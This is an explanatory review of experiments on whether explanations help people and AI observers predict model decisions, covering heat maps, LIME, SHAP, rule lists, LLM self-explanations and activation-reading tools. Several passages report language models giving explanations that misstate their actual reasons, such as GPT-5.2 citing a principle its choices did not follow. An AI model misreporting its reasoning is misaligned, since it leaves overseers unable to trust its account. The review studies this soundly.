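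One edited review shows how explanations can fail. The network had judged "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" to be positive. It judged the review negative after "bittersweet" was changed to "teary", "rich" to "vibrant" and "human" to "devoid". The anchor for the original decision was the word "bittersweet", so it didn't apply to the edited review. LIME listed all three changed words but gave them weights too small to suggest that the decision would change. With explanations, students got only 7 of 13 predictions right.

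### Where to look and what to look for

The students predicted first without explanations and then with them, on cases they had already seen, so practice may account for some of the improvement. Colin and colleagues criticised this design in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* and gave each type of explanation to a different group. They recruited 1,150 people online and, after screening, analysed the results of about 240 in each of three experiments. Participants had three rounds of training, each with five images, and after each round they predicted the classifier's decisions on seven new images.

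Most groups trained with heat maps from one of six attribution methods, which highlight the parts of an image that mattered most to the classifier's decision. One group had no explanations. Another saw heat maps unrelated to the classifier, in case seeing any heat map made people pay more attention.

The first classifier distinguished huskies from wolves but relied on the background, such as snow or grass. The second sorted leaves from two plant families that are hard for non-experts to tell apart. The third often confused two species of fox. The table gives the share of decisions that participants in some of the groups predicted, averaged over the three rounds.

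| Training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 62% | 75% | 60% |
| Unrelated heat map | 59% | 77% | 56% |
| Saliency | 66% | 85% | 60% |
| SmoothGrad | 74% | 85% | 56% |
| Grad-CAM | 82% | 83% | 54% |

Grad-CAM produced by far the largest gain, in the experiment with huskies and wolves, but participants who trained with it did no better than the comparison group on foxes. None of the six methods clearly helped with foxes. Only SmoothGrad gave a statistically significant benefit in both of the other experiments.

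Colin and colleagues suspect that heat maps don't help people predict the classifier's decisions about foxes because the maps show which part of an image matters, but not which feature of that part. If a map highlights the snow behind a wolf, a viewer can guess the rule at once. If it highlights a fox's ear, the viewer still doesn't know whether the classifier relies on the ear's length, shape or colour. They also found that heat maps helped less when the highlighted areas looked more alike in the two classes. This supports their explanation, but they tested only three pairs of classes, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

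They also scored each method for faithfulness by removing the pixels its heat maps marked as most important and measuring how much the classifier's confidence fell. These scores didn't predict which methods would help people, and some of the least helpful methods scored among the best.

### Foreseeing a model's mistakes

A person who can predict a model may not notice when it is wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) describes four experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. The model was a weighted sum of either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Some participants could see its weights, for example $350,000 for each bathroom, while others saw only its estimates. Everyone saw the same estimates for almost all the apartments, so any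 difference between the groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

In the first two experiments, participants also predicted the model's estimate before seeing it. Those who could see the two-feature model did best, and those who could see all eight weights did worst, even worse than people who saw no weights. Showing people a model can therefore help them predict its estimates, but only if the model is small enough for them to use.

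The researchers then showed everyone an imaginary apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model overpriced it because every bathroom added $350,000, regardless of the number of bedrooms. Participants who could see the model's weights could in principle have spotted this, but they corrected the estimate less than those who couldn't see the weights.

The people who saw no weights apparently assumed that the model would account for the odd layout, so they predicted a lower estimate than it gave. Their predictions were wrong, but closer to a sensible price.

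Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the weights distracted people from the apartment itself. In the third experiment, participants first estimated every price on their own, and seeing the weights no longer made them worse at correcting the model. In the fourth, seeing the weights made participants worse at this again, but the effect essentially disappeared when a notice pointed out the unusual combination of rooms. Such a notice is a simple remedy if somebody can recognise the unusual cases in advance. The researchers had designed the misleading apartment by reading the model's weights, so a visible model did help experts who had time to look for its weaknesses.

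Jalali and colleagues tested whether people could use LIME or SHAP explanations to predict a model's mistakes. Their 46 participants had experience in data science or machine learning, though most were new to explanation methods. A neural network sorted homes in Boston into three price classes. After studying explanations for one home in each class, participants predicted the network's decisions on two others. The network had put both of these homes in too low a class.

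They were right in 35 of 92 cases, or 38 percent, compared with the 33 percent expected from guessing among three classes. Fourteen of their answers were "I do not know". Many SHAP users correctly identified the home's true price class, which was not the class the network predicted. Participants then saw explanations for homes close to a decision boundary, including some that the network had misclassified, and tried again. They were right in 54 cases, or 59 percent.

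The improvement suggests that explanations of ordinary decisions reveal little about where a model goes wrong, and that examples near the boundary reveal more. But participants were answering the same questions about the same two homes for a second time, which may also have helped. The study also had no group without explanations, so it can't show how much LIME or SHAP contributed.

A separate task tested how well participants understood the explanations, rather than how well they predicted decisions, by asking how the features had influenced decisions. SHAP users' average score fell from 8.2 for a home far from the decision boundary to 5.6 for one close to it, while LIME users' scores did not change significantly. This comparison covers only two homes, but if the result holds more widely, SHAP explanations are hardest to understand when a small change is most likely to alter the decision.

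### Explanations that are partly wrong

Real explanations vary in faithfulness, and researchers rarely know the model's true reasons well enough to measure this exactly. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by inventing an AI whose reasons they knew. They drew random curves and added either a peak (class A) or a valley (class B) to a short stretch of each. This AI classified each curve by the added peak or valley, which was hard to find among the curve's other ups and downs.

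Participants saw each curve with a heat map. For one group, the heat map correctly highlighted the stretch with the added peak or valley. For the other groups, the researchers shifted the highlighting sideways so that only 85, 70 or 55 percent of it covered the right stretch. Even with a correct heat map, participants had to look at the curve underneath to work out the answer. The 200 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, made 20 predictions with feedback and then 20 without.

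| Correctness of the heat map | Participants | Decisions predicted | Could state the AI's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Guessing would give 50 percent, so the heat maps were almost useless to people once 30 percent of the highlighting was in the wrong place. Making them even worse had little effect. The result for heat maps that were 85 percent correct is inconclusive, because the data are compatible with both a 15-point loss and no loss compared with fully correct heat maps. Many explanation methods may differ in faithfulness by about this much, and it remains unclear whether such differences matter to users.

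Every group had some kind of heat map, so the experiment can't show whether a mostly wrong explanation is worse than no explanation. In Colin and colleagues' experiments, unrelated heat maps made people's predictions slightly worse in two settings and no worse in the third.

Participants who saw fully correct heat maps predicted 69 percent of the decisions on average, but their results were split. Of the 51 participants, 23 correctly predicted at least 16 of the 20 decisions, while many of the others did little better than guessing. When asked what pattern the AI used, six people in this group described only the highlighting and never mentioned the curve. They may not have understood what the heat map was for. In the 70 and 55 percent groups, nobody correctly predicted more than 15 decisions. Errors in the explanations therefore mainly reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict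 the AI, rather than making everyone slightly worse at it.

### Predicting well without knowing the rule

Of the 23 people who did well with correct heat maps, only 12 could describe the rule. Nine described a wrong rule, such as the curve's overall trend, and two described none. Luck can't explain the high scores, since someone who guesses gets at least 16 of 20 right only about once in 170 attempts.

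Baer and colleagues suggest that these people may have associated certain shapes with certain classes without learning the correct rule, or may have known the rule but been unable to put it into words. The difference would matter on unfamiliar inputs. A person who believes that the AI follows the overall trend might predict well only when the trend and the highlighted shape agree. A good score on a simulation test is therefore evidence of understanding, but doesn't prove it.

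People can also state the rule and still predict badly. When the heat maps were 85 percent correct, 17 participants stated the rule, but 9 of them predicted fewer than 16 decisions correctly. Some may have mentioned peaks without understanding the rule, and others may have looked for a peak in the wrong place because the highlighting had shifted.

People's sense of understanding was a poor guide to how well they predicted the AI's decisions. In the group with fully correct heat maps, 59 percent agreed that they understood how the AI worked. In the 55 percent group, 37 percent still agreed, although their predictions were barely better than guesses. Hase and Bansal asked students to rate how well each explanation showed the reasons for a decision, and found no evidence that higher ratings went with better predictions. The combination of methods received some of the highest ratings but did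 not clearly improve predictions. A regulator who wants to know whether a lender's explanations help applicants should therefore test whether applicants can predict the lender's decisions, not just ask whether they feel informed.

### Rules, weights and memory

Heat maps leave people to work out the rule themselves, but an explanation can also state an approximate rule for the whole model. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, compared two ways of doing this. Participants predicted the decisions of a small neural network that used six features to sort either wines by quality or mushrooms into edible and poisonous. One group saw a decision tree, another saw a list of weights to multiply by the features and add up, and a third sometimes saw one and sometimes the other. Each type of explanation agreed with the network in 90 percent of the test cases.

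Each of the 340 participants made 40 predictions, some with the explanation on screen and some from memory. With the tree in view, they correctly predicted 79 percent of the decisions on mushrooms and 75 percent of those on wines. From memory, they predicted 64 percent correctly for both. Hiding the weights made no significant difference.

In earlier interviews, the researchers asked 24 students to think aloud. Students who used the tree had to remember which feature came next and its exact threshold, and one compared a value with 0.56 when the correct threshold was 0.72. Some students who used the weights ignored the numbers and remembered only which features counted for or against a class, which was crude but easy to remember.

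Neither the tree nor the weights worked better overall. For mushrooms, where the features had less linear effects, people who could see their explanation did better with the tree (79 percent against 66). For wines, people working from memory did better with the weights (72 percent against 64). Earlier findings on whether rules or weights are easier to use had conflicted, and differences in data and memory demands could explain some of the conflict.

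Participants then had to change one feature as little as possible so that the network would reverse its decision. This is Doshi-Velez and Kim's original version of counterfactual simulation, and it closely resembles what a refused applicant must do to get a different decision next time. People succeeded in 44 percent of attempts with weights and 27 percent with the tree for wines, but the difference was not significant for mushrooms.

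The explanations may partly cause these failures. The tree's thresholds only approximate the network's decision boundary, so a change just large enough to reverse the tree's decision may not reverse the network's. An explanation that predicts nine decisions in ten can therefore still mislead an applicant about how much to change. Bin Rawshan and colleagues built a computer model of how people reason in this task, and the changes it proposed succeeded more often when they went further past the threshold.

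These participants were probably better than average at reading explanations, because the researchers had excluded 300 people who failed a comprehension check. The sessions lasted 51 minutes on average, compared with about 12 minutes in Baer and colleagues' experiment and between five and eight in Colin and colleagues'. A loan officer who works with the same model for months could learn far more, both from explanations and from the model's decisions. But that model would probably have many more than six features, so it is hard to say whether these experiments make explanations look better or worse than they would be at work.

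### A language model's own explanations

Language models can explain their answers in ordinary sentences, which people can read without training. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested whether such explanations help people predict GPT-4's answers. Participants read a yes/no question, GPT-4's answer and a changed version of the question. They then predicted GPT-4's answer to the changed version, with or without seeing its explanation of the first answer. For example, "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" might become a question about a sports car. Hong and Roth used 50 questions, with seven changed versions of each, and told participants to predict the model's answer rather than give their own.

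The researchers used two kinds of explanation, step-by-step reasoning and justifications that GPT-4 wrote after answering. They improved people's predictions, and participants' written reasons suggest that they used the explanations. How much the explanations helped depended strongly on how the researchers had changed the question, so an experiment with only one kind of change could easily make explanations seem more or less helpful than they are.

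This result is compatible with the evidence that language models often misreport how they reached an answer, because an unfaithful explanation can still indicate what else the model is likely to say. For example, if a model writes that most cars are faster than a cheetah, a reader can guess what it will answer about a sports car, even if that sentence played no part in its first answer.

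## Experiments in which AI models do the predicting

To test a language model's explanation properly, someone has to predict the model's answers to several changed questions. Hong and Roth recruited 28 volunteers to do this for explanations of only 50 questions. Other language models can make many thousands of predictions cheaply, so researchers have started to use them as observers.

### From human to AI observers

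In *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), Chen, Zhong and colleagues ran the first counterfactual simulation tests on explanations that models write in ordinary sentences. Suppose a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to answer that penguins can fly too, and the explanation passes the test only if it does. In a real case, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca because most Moroccans are Muslims and pork is uncommon there. A reader would infer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but GPT-4 answered that it isn't.

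People disagree about what an explanation implies. After reading an explanation that compared the average lifespans of monkeys and humans, some participants thought they could predict the model's answer to "Can turtles outlive sharks?", while others thought they couldn't. Chen and colleagues therefore asked more narrowly whether the explanation, together with common sense, implies a particular answer. They dropped the changed questions for which it implied none, and called the share of correct predictions among the rest the explanation's precision.

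On yes/no questions about general knowledge, explanations by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision of 77 to 84 percent. Precision had a correlation of only about 0.02 with how factual and coherent people found an explanation. Training models to write explanations that people like may therefore do little to make the models easier to predict.

Chen and colleagues also checked whether GPT-4 could replace the human observers. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. On the general-knowledge questions, people agreed with one another at 0.50 and with GPT-4 at 0.49. On a second task, in which the model being explained had to pick the better of two replies to a post, the figures were 0.27 and 0.30. GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other, but their own agreement was well short of perfect.

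The observers always had explanations when they made predictions, so a precision of 80 percent doesn't show how much the explanations contributed. In one check, the researchers made a model justify the answer it had not chosen, and precision fell from 83 to 38 percent. But the observers also saw that answer, which could have misled them on its own.

### Measuring what an explanation adds

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) added the missing comparison in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They took seven datasets, covering heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, staff turnover, income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas in traffic, and turned each case into a short description followed by a question with two possible answers. For example, a model might read about a young, married researcher with a low salary and a short commute, and say whether she is likely to leave the company soon.

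For the changed version of each case, they used another case from the same data that differed in at most two features. Most of these changed cases described real people, whereas artificial edits can produce patients who make no medical sense. They used 1,000 pairs from each of the seven datasets, or 7,000 in all.

The researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model answered the original question and explained its answer. Five observer models then predicted its answer to the changed version, once without the explanation and once with it. If A is the share of correct predictions, the normalized simulatability gain (NSG) is

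$$\mathrm{NSG}=\frac{A_{\text{with}}-A_{\text{without}}}{1-A_{\text{without}}}$$

Suppose an observer correctly predicts 70 of 100 answers without explanations and 79 with them. The explanations added nine correct predictions out of a possible 30, so the NSG is 9/30, or 30 percent. Dividing by the possible gain makes the comparison fairer to models that are easy to predict without explanations, since an observer who starts at 90 can gain at most ten. An NSG of 100 percent means that the observer predicted every answer correctly with the explanations, and a negative NSG means that the explanations made the predictions less accurate.

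Explanations from all 18 models helped the observers, with an NSG of between 11 and 37 percent, so the best models' explanations removed about a third of the observers' errors. Accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The benefit varied greatly by subject, from 43 percent for diabetes to 6 percent for the traffic dilemmas.

Even a perfect explanation could not have removed every prediction error, because models sometimes answer the same question differently when asked again. Mayne and colleagues had two models answer each changed question many times and calculated the NSG for an imaginary observer who always knew the model's most likely answer. This observer's NSG was 78 percent for Qwen3-32B and 91 percent for Gemma-3-27B, compared with 36 and 35 percent for the actual explanations. Randomness therefore accounts for some, but not most, of the shortfall from 100 percent.

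### Explanations written by other models

An explanation might help an observer simply because it contains sensible remarks about heart disease, whichever model wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. They used the three best models from each family.

| Model family | NSG with its own explanations | NSG with other models' explanations |
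|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations did better in every model family, even when the replacement came from a stronger model. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some knowledge of themselves that an outsider lacks. Some of this knowledge could come from reasoning that a model wrote before answering, but the Gemma models write no such reasoning and their own explanations still had an advantage.

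The advantage is small, however, because other models' explanations provided between 88 and 95 percent of the benefit. Another capable model that saw the case and the answer could therefore supply most of the information that helped the observers, such as which symptoms usually matter. This information still helps people predict the model, but it is weak evidence that the model has reported how it reached its decision.

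### A principle that failed

In one of the traffic dilemmas, a car would kill four men if it continued straight ahead and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue. It explained that the numbers were equal, so it would "follow the principle of not taking active measures". In the changed version, the men and women swapped places. A reader of the explanation would have predicted that GPT-5.2 would continue again, but it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

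In both versions, GPT-5.2 chose the outcome in which the men died. One pair of answers can't show that the victims' gender determined the choices, but the stated principle clearly didn't determine them.

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading it. This happened in about 15 percent of cases for the smallest Qwen model, 7.7 percent for GPT-5.2, 6.4 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.8 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. Someone who relies on a single explanation has no obvious way to tell whether it is highly misleading.

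The researchers also looked for signs that models were hiding prejudice. If they were, explanations should have misled observers more often when the changed version altered a person's race or sex. In the questions about income, changing these features did not affect the risk of misleading observers, but changing education or occupation raised it. The problem seems to have been more that the models described their use of relevant features poorly than that they hid their use of race or sex. The traffic dilemmas were a partial exception, as changes in features linked to social values raised the risk slightly.

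### People and models on the same questions

Hong and Roth gave similar tasks to people and to AI observers. The people correctly predicted 61.4 percent of GPT-4's answers without explanations and 63.4 percent with them. That is roughly 15 more correct predictions out of 700, a gain small enough that it may be due to chance. With explanations, however, people's average confidence in their predictions rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale.

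Participants had the most trouble with questions that added a condition meant to reverse the answer. One original question was whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley, and GPT-4 answered no. The changed question supposed that someone had altered the Oscars to the size, shape and weight of standard pins. On questions of this type, participants were right 36 percent of the time without explanations and 40 percent with them, both worse than chance. Some wrote that the explanation did not address the changed condition.

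The AI observers appeared to benefit far more than people did. Accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 15 for the stronger GPT-4.1. But the AI observers could decline to guess, which counted as an error, while people always had to choose. The table shows how GPT-4.1 did on one set of changed questions, with GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning as the explanation.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
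|---|---|---|
| Questions on which it made a guess | 77% | 92% |
| Correct, counting refusals as errors | 66% | 81% |
| Correct when it guessed | 86% | 88% |

Most of the 15-point gain came from the observer guessing on many more questions, which it did without becoming less accurate. This is a real benefit, but it is different from correcting wrong predictions, and an experiment that forces everyone to guess can't measure it. Much of the gap between people and AI observers may therefore come from the scoring.

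On the questions that both had answered, the people and an AI observer made the same prediction only about 60 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from random guessing. GPT-4's agreement with people in Chen and colleagues' study therefore looks less reassuring, and an explanation that helps an AI observer may not help a person.

### Highlighted sentences and written reasons

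AI observers cost little to run, so researchers can compare many kinds of explanation on the same questions. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* compares them for three small language models that answered questions about a Wikipedia passage. GPT-5-mini was the observer, and the changed question was another question about the same passage. Some questions had no answer in the passage, and the small models were supposed to recognise this.

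Some explanations were feature attributions from a version of SHAP for text, which the researchers turned into sentences such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". In other cases, the model wrote its own explanation, either by reasoning step by step before answering or by justifying its answer afterwards. The table gives the percentage-point increase in the share of answers that the observer predicted exactly.

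| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most important sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Most important sentence and words | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Justification written afterwards | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Attribution rewritten in fluent prose | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Most important words | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

Single words were useless, probably because they lack context. Heat maps of foxes had a similar problem, since they showed people where to look but not what to look for. When a language model rewrote the attributions to be more fluent, they lost most of their value. A reader who judged explanations by how well they read would therefore have preferred some of the least helpful ones.

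In one case, the question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. Without an explanation, the observer predicted that the model would give a date. According to the model's reasoning, the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine. After seeing this, the observer correctly changed its prediction to "no answer".

That remark describes the passage rather than the model, so it would help to predict any careful reader's answers. The researchers therefore tested whether one model's reasoning helps to predict another's answers. Llama's reasoning raised prediction accuracy by 24 points for Llama's own answers and by an average of 18 points for those of the other two models. As in Mayne and colleagues' experiment, most of the benefit was not specific to the model that wrote the explanation.

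The large advantage of step-by-step reasoning over later justifications may also be specific to this task. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Hong and Roth found a clear difference between the two on yes/no questions about general knowledge. When every question is about one passage, reasoning that summarises part of the passage may also help with the next question.

### The misread randomNum function

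These experiments mostly used short questions of a standard form. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studied unexpected behaviour in replies to long, varied prompts, most of them from real conversations with chatbots. Its method, CHIVE, collects 30 replies to each prompt, and an AI investigator looks for odd behaviour that occurs regularly. The investigator then edits the prompt in 10 to 15 ways, collects 30 new replies to each version and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. A separate AI judge checks whether the results support the investigator's explanation of the behaviour.

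In one conversation, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain a program with a function called randomNum. The function multiplies a random fraction by its first number, rounds down and adds its second number, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a whole number from 2 to 11. But the programmer had named the two numbers "max" and "min", and in 26 of 30 replies Gemma gave the wrong range, such as 2 to 9.

The error appeared in only 1 of 30 replies when the investigator renamed the two numbers "a" and "b", but in 57 percent when the names were "upper" and "lower". It persisted in 73 percent of replies when a code comment explained what the numbers really did. Gemma had traced the arithmetic correctly but then gave a range that fitted the names.

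The researchers used such investigations to build a prediction test. An observer reads the conversation and a proposed edit, then estimates the probability that the edit would change the behaviour's rate by at least 30 percentage points. To keep the right answers clear, the researchers included only edits that had changed the rate by at least 50 points or by at most 15.

### Reading a model's activations

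Karvonen and colleagues used this test to evaluate three tools that read a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. A natural-language autoencoder describes an activation in a sentence or two. A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation down into a list of labelled features, such as topics or grammatical patterns.

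The table shows how well three observers predicted the effects of edits on Gemma-3-27B. The score is the chance that an observer gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen true claim than to a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Observer | Conversation only | With oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
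| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped, and two made Gemini clearly worse. The result was the same with a second model, Qwen3-8B, and when the researchers varied how much the observer could use the tools.

The tools' output usually mentioned the part of the prompt that the edit would change and the resulting behaviour, but not the connection between them. The natural-language autoencoder's output stated the cause for only three of 479 edits that changed the behaviour.

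Sometimes the tools' output was informative. For example, Gemma had recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. The proposed edit was a reminder that the chatbot had to reply in natural language. The descriptions of Gemma's activations didn't mention the difference between programs that can generate text and those that can't, so the observer correctly lowered its estimate of how likely the reminder was to matter.

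In another case, descriptions of Gemma's activations misled the observer. A user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which the user hadn't mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool in the prompt. The observer without the descriptions noticed this, but the one with them wrongly concluded that Gemma had picked a celebrity, because the descriptions mentioned many famous streamers.

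The same kinds of tools have helped auditors find behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. Such training can leave something in the activations that stands out because it is unrelated to the prompt, whereas a natural mistake usually comes from an ordinary part of the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues also studied only tools that read activations. They did not let observers alter activations, because that would come close to running the experiment instead of predicting its result.

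### Training a model to predict itself

Karvonen and colleagues trained two models, Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, each on nearly 40,000 claims about how edits would affect its own behaviour. On claims from new investigations, both models improved substantially and came within 0.03 of Claude Opus 4.8's score. They also improved on staged conversations unlike their training data.

The training also carried over to a different kind of question. In one test, people described a quarrel and asked whether they had been in the wrong, adding their own opinion. The model gave a verdict and then had to predict whether the verdict would change without that opinion. Before training, Qwen3-8B answered yes every time. After training, it answered yes in 82 percent of the cases in which the opinion had mattered and in 9 percent of those in which it had not. The larger model always answered no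 before training. After training, it answered yes in only 11 percent of the cases in which the opinion had mattered, and in none of the others.

This improvement apparently came from learning patterns in Qwen's or Llama's behaviour that any model could learn from the same examples, so it doesn't show that the models learned to examine their own internal workings. When the researchers trained another model, Llama-3.1-8B, on the same claims about Qwen3-8B, it predicted Qwen's behaviour just as well as Qwen did. Likewise, Qwen trained on claims about Llama predicted Llama's behaviour just as well as Llama did.

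### Behaviours the test left out

Karvonen and colleagues tried to include only behaviours that an observer could reasonably be expected to predict. Models often change details for no apparent reason. For example, a small rewording can change the name of a story's heroine from Sarah to Anna. The researchers didn't expect anyone to predict such changes from what is now known about a model, so they removed them from the test. They also removed edits whose effect did not reappear in a second trial and edits that changed several things at once. These removals, along with some balancing of true and false claims, cut the test for Gemma from 4,433 claims to 1,294.

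The score of 0.81 therefore describes only Gemma's more predictable behaviour. When the researchers repeated the comparison with all 4,433 claims, the observer's scores were a few points lower, and the tools still didn't help. Even among the claims with the vaguest causes, the two trained Qwen models scored about 0.85 on those about their own behaviour.

### An observer who already knows the answer

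AI observers may answer the question themselves and ignore the explanation, which could affect all of these experiments. To examine this, Poché and colleagues had four language models try to predict the decisions of programs that classify texts, for example by sorting biographies by profession. As in Hase and Bansal's experiment with students, half of the decisions in the test were wrong, so an observer that always gave the true answer would score 50 percent.

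Yet observers who knew only the task and the names of the categories scored above 70 percent on several datasets. Predicting every correct decision would have earned them only 50 points, so at least 20 points must have come from the wrong decisions. They therefore predicted at least 40 percent of the program's mistakes without seeing any of its decisions or explanations. Language models and simpler classifiers apparently tend to misjudge the same texts.

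Adding explanations changed few predictions. One explanation method described a program's dentist category with words such as "Dentistry" and "teeth", and another with "Scholarship" and "Professor". Observers averaged 71 percent with either method. Explanations made the clearest difference when the categories were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance.

Researchers can replace the category names with labels such as "Class_1", so that an observer can't rely on what it already knows about dentists, for example. But Poché and colleagues found that explanations can then score well by revealing the names. The best-scoring explanation revealed only that a label stood for "surgeon", not how the program recognises surgeons. Poché and colleagues recommend including such an explanation in every comparison to warn of this problem, and testing observers on more of the program's mistakes and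 on less familiar tasks. Their observers were fairly small models that did not reason before answering, so stronger models may make more use of explanations.

An observer who ignores explanations makes the same predictions with and without them. This weakness can hide a benefit, but it can't produce the gains that Mayne and colleagues measured. It also doesn't explain the negative result in the CHIVE study, where the observer used the tools' output and changed between 8 and 16 percent of its answers. The corrections and new errors roughly cancelled out.

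### Why the results differ

Activation tools and self-explanations are different methods, so one can fail without contradicting the other's success. But Karvonen and colleagues also asked the two Qwen models to explain their own odd behaviour, and gave the explanations to five observers of varying ability. These explanations helped none of the observers. After the researchers trained the models on the investigators' explanations, the models' new explanations helped the weakest observers but misled the strongest with confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

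Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their result may differ from Mayne and colleagues' because the tasks differ. A patient described in a table has perhaps eight or ten features, and the changed version alters one or two. An explanation that names the deciding feature therefore helps a lot in predicting the new answer. In a long conversation, the cause could be almost anything, including the name of a parameter or a default setting in an unrelated tool.

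The CHIVE investigator also selected behaviour because it was unexpected, which favours cases where the obvious explanation fails. One prompt asked a reasoning version of Qwen3-8B to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. The model chose *Phineas and Ferb* every time and wrote in its reasoning that the show had been a big hit. But the show was first on the list, and when the investigator moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 replies. For ordinary decisions, the obvious explanation may be right more often, and a model that states it will help its observers.

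The observers also started with different information. In Mayne and colleagues' study, an observer without the explanation saw only a one-word answer, while the CHIVE observers saw the model's whole reply, which may already contain much of what an explanation would add. Hong and Roth found that stronger observers have less to gain from explanations. But observer strength can't be the whole reason for the different results, since even the weakest observer in the CHIVE study, Gemma-3-12B, gained nothing from the untrained models' explanations.

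The studies also disagree about self-knowledge, but the conflict may be smaller than it looks. If the observer starts at 70 percent accuracy, a three-point advantage in NSG equals only about one point of accuracy, and a test with about 1,500 claims could easily miss a difference that small. Karvonen and colleagues note that other researchers found an advantage with the same pair of models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on a narrower task that used only hints. A model may need far more training before it shows self-knowledge on varied tasks, or the effect may be fragile.

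None of these studies tested explanations of ordinary behaviour in long conversations. Repeating Mayne and colleagues' comparison on replies from such conversations would help show whether explanations fail because the prompts are long or because the behaviour is strange.

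## Simple models and statistical forecasts

Explanations of complex models have helped observers predict them in some experiments but not others. There are also ways to make decisions more predictable without explaining a complex model. A lender could replace its model with a rule short enough to print on the application form. Or it could keep the model and forecast its behavior from past records, much as an insurer forecasts accidents without knowing who will have one.

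### Rudin's case for simple models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues that courts, hospitals and lenders should use interpretable models for decisions that seriously affect people. An explanation that matched a complex model in every case could replace the model. If it agrees with the model only 90 percent of the time, it is wrong the other 10 percent, and a reader can't tell which cases those are.

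Rudin concludes that people can trust neither the explanation nor the model. That conclusion is too strong if the aim is prediction, because an explanation that is right nine times in ten can be very useful. But Rudin's argument is a good reason to prefer an exact rule where one is available.

An explanation can match a model's outputs and still be unfaithful to how the model works. COMPAS is a commercial tool for predicting reoffending. In American data, age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a separate model could use race to imitate COMPAS fairly well even if COMPAS doesn't use race. Rudin thinks ProPublica overlooked this when it fitted a simple formula to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in the formula, and inferred that it mattered in COMPAS.

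Rudin argues that, contrary to the usual objection, simple models are no less accurate than complex ones, at least for tables of meaningful features such as age, income and past arrests. In a project she worked on to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the accuracy of different methods on the same data differed by at most 1 percent. Being able to read the models helped the team find mistakes in the data, and correcting these improved the predictions far more than changing the method did. In a 2018 contest run by the credit-scoring company FICO, entrants had to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. According to Rudin, interpretable models did just as well as the black boxes.

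Rudin also expects accurate simple models to exist in many fields because of the Rashomon effect, in which many different models are about equally accurate. The larger and more varied this set of models is, the more likely it is to include a simple one. But Rudin acknowledges that retraining may then produce a different simple model.

### Three rules for reoffending

Rudin's main example is a list of rules that a program called CORELS found in data from Broward County, Florida. It predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years:

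1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

CORELS looks for the list that makes the following total as small as possible:

$$\text{share of training cases misclassified}+\lambda\times\text{number of rules}$$

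If λ is 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be worth including. There are far too many possible lists to try them all, but CORELS can prove that large groups of them can't contain the best one. It found the best list for the Florida data in under a minute.

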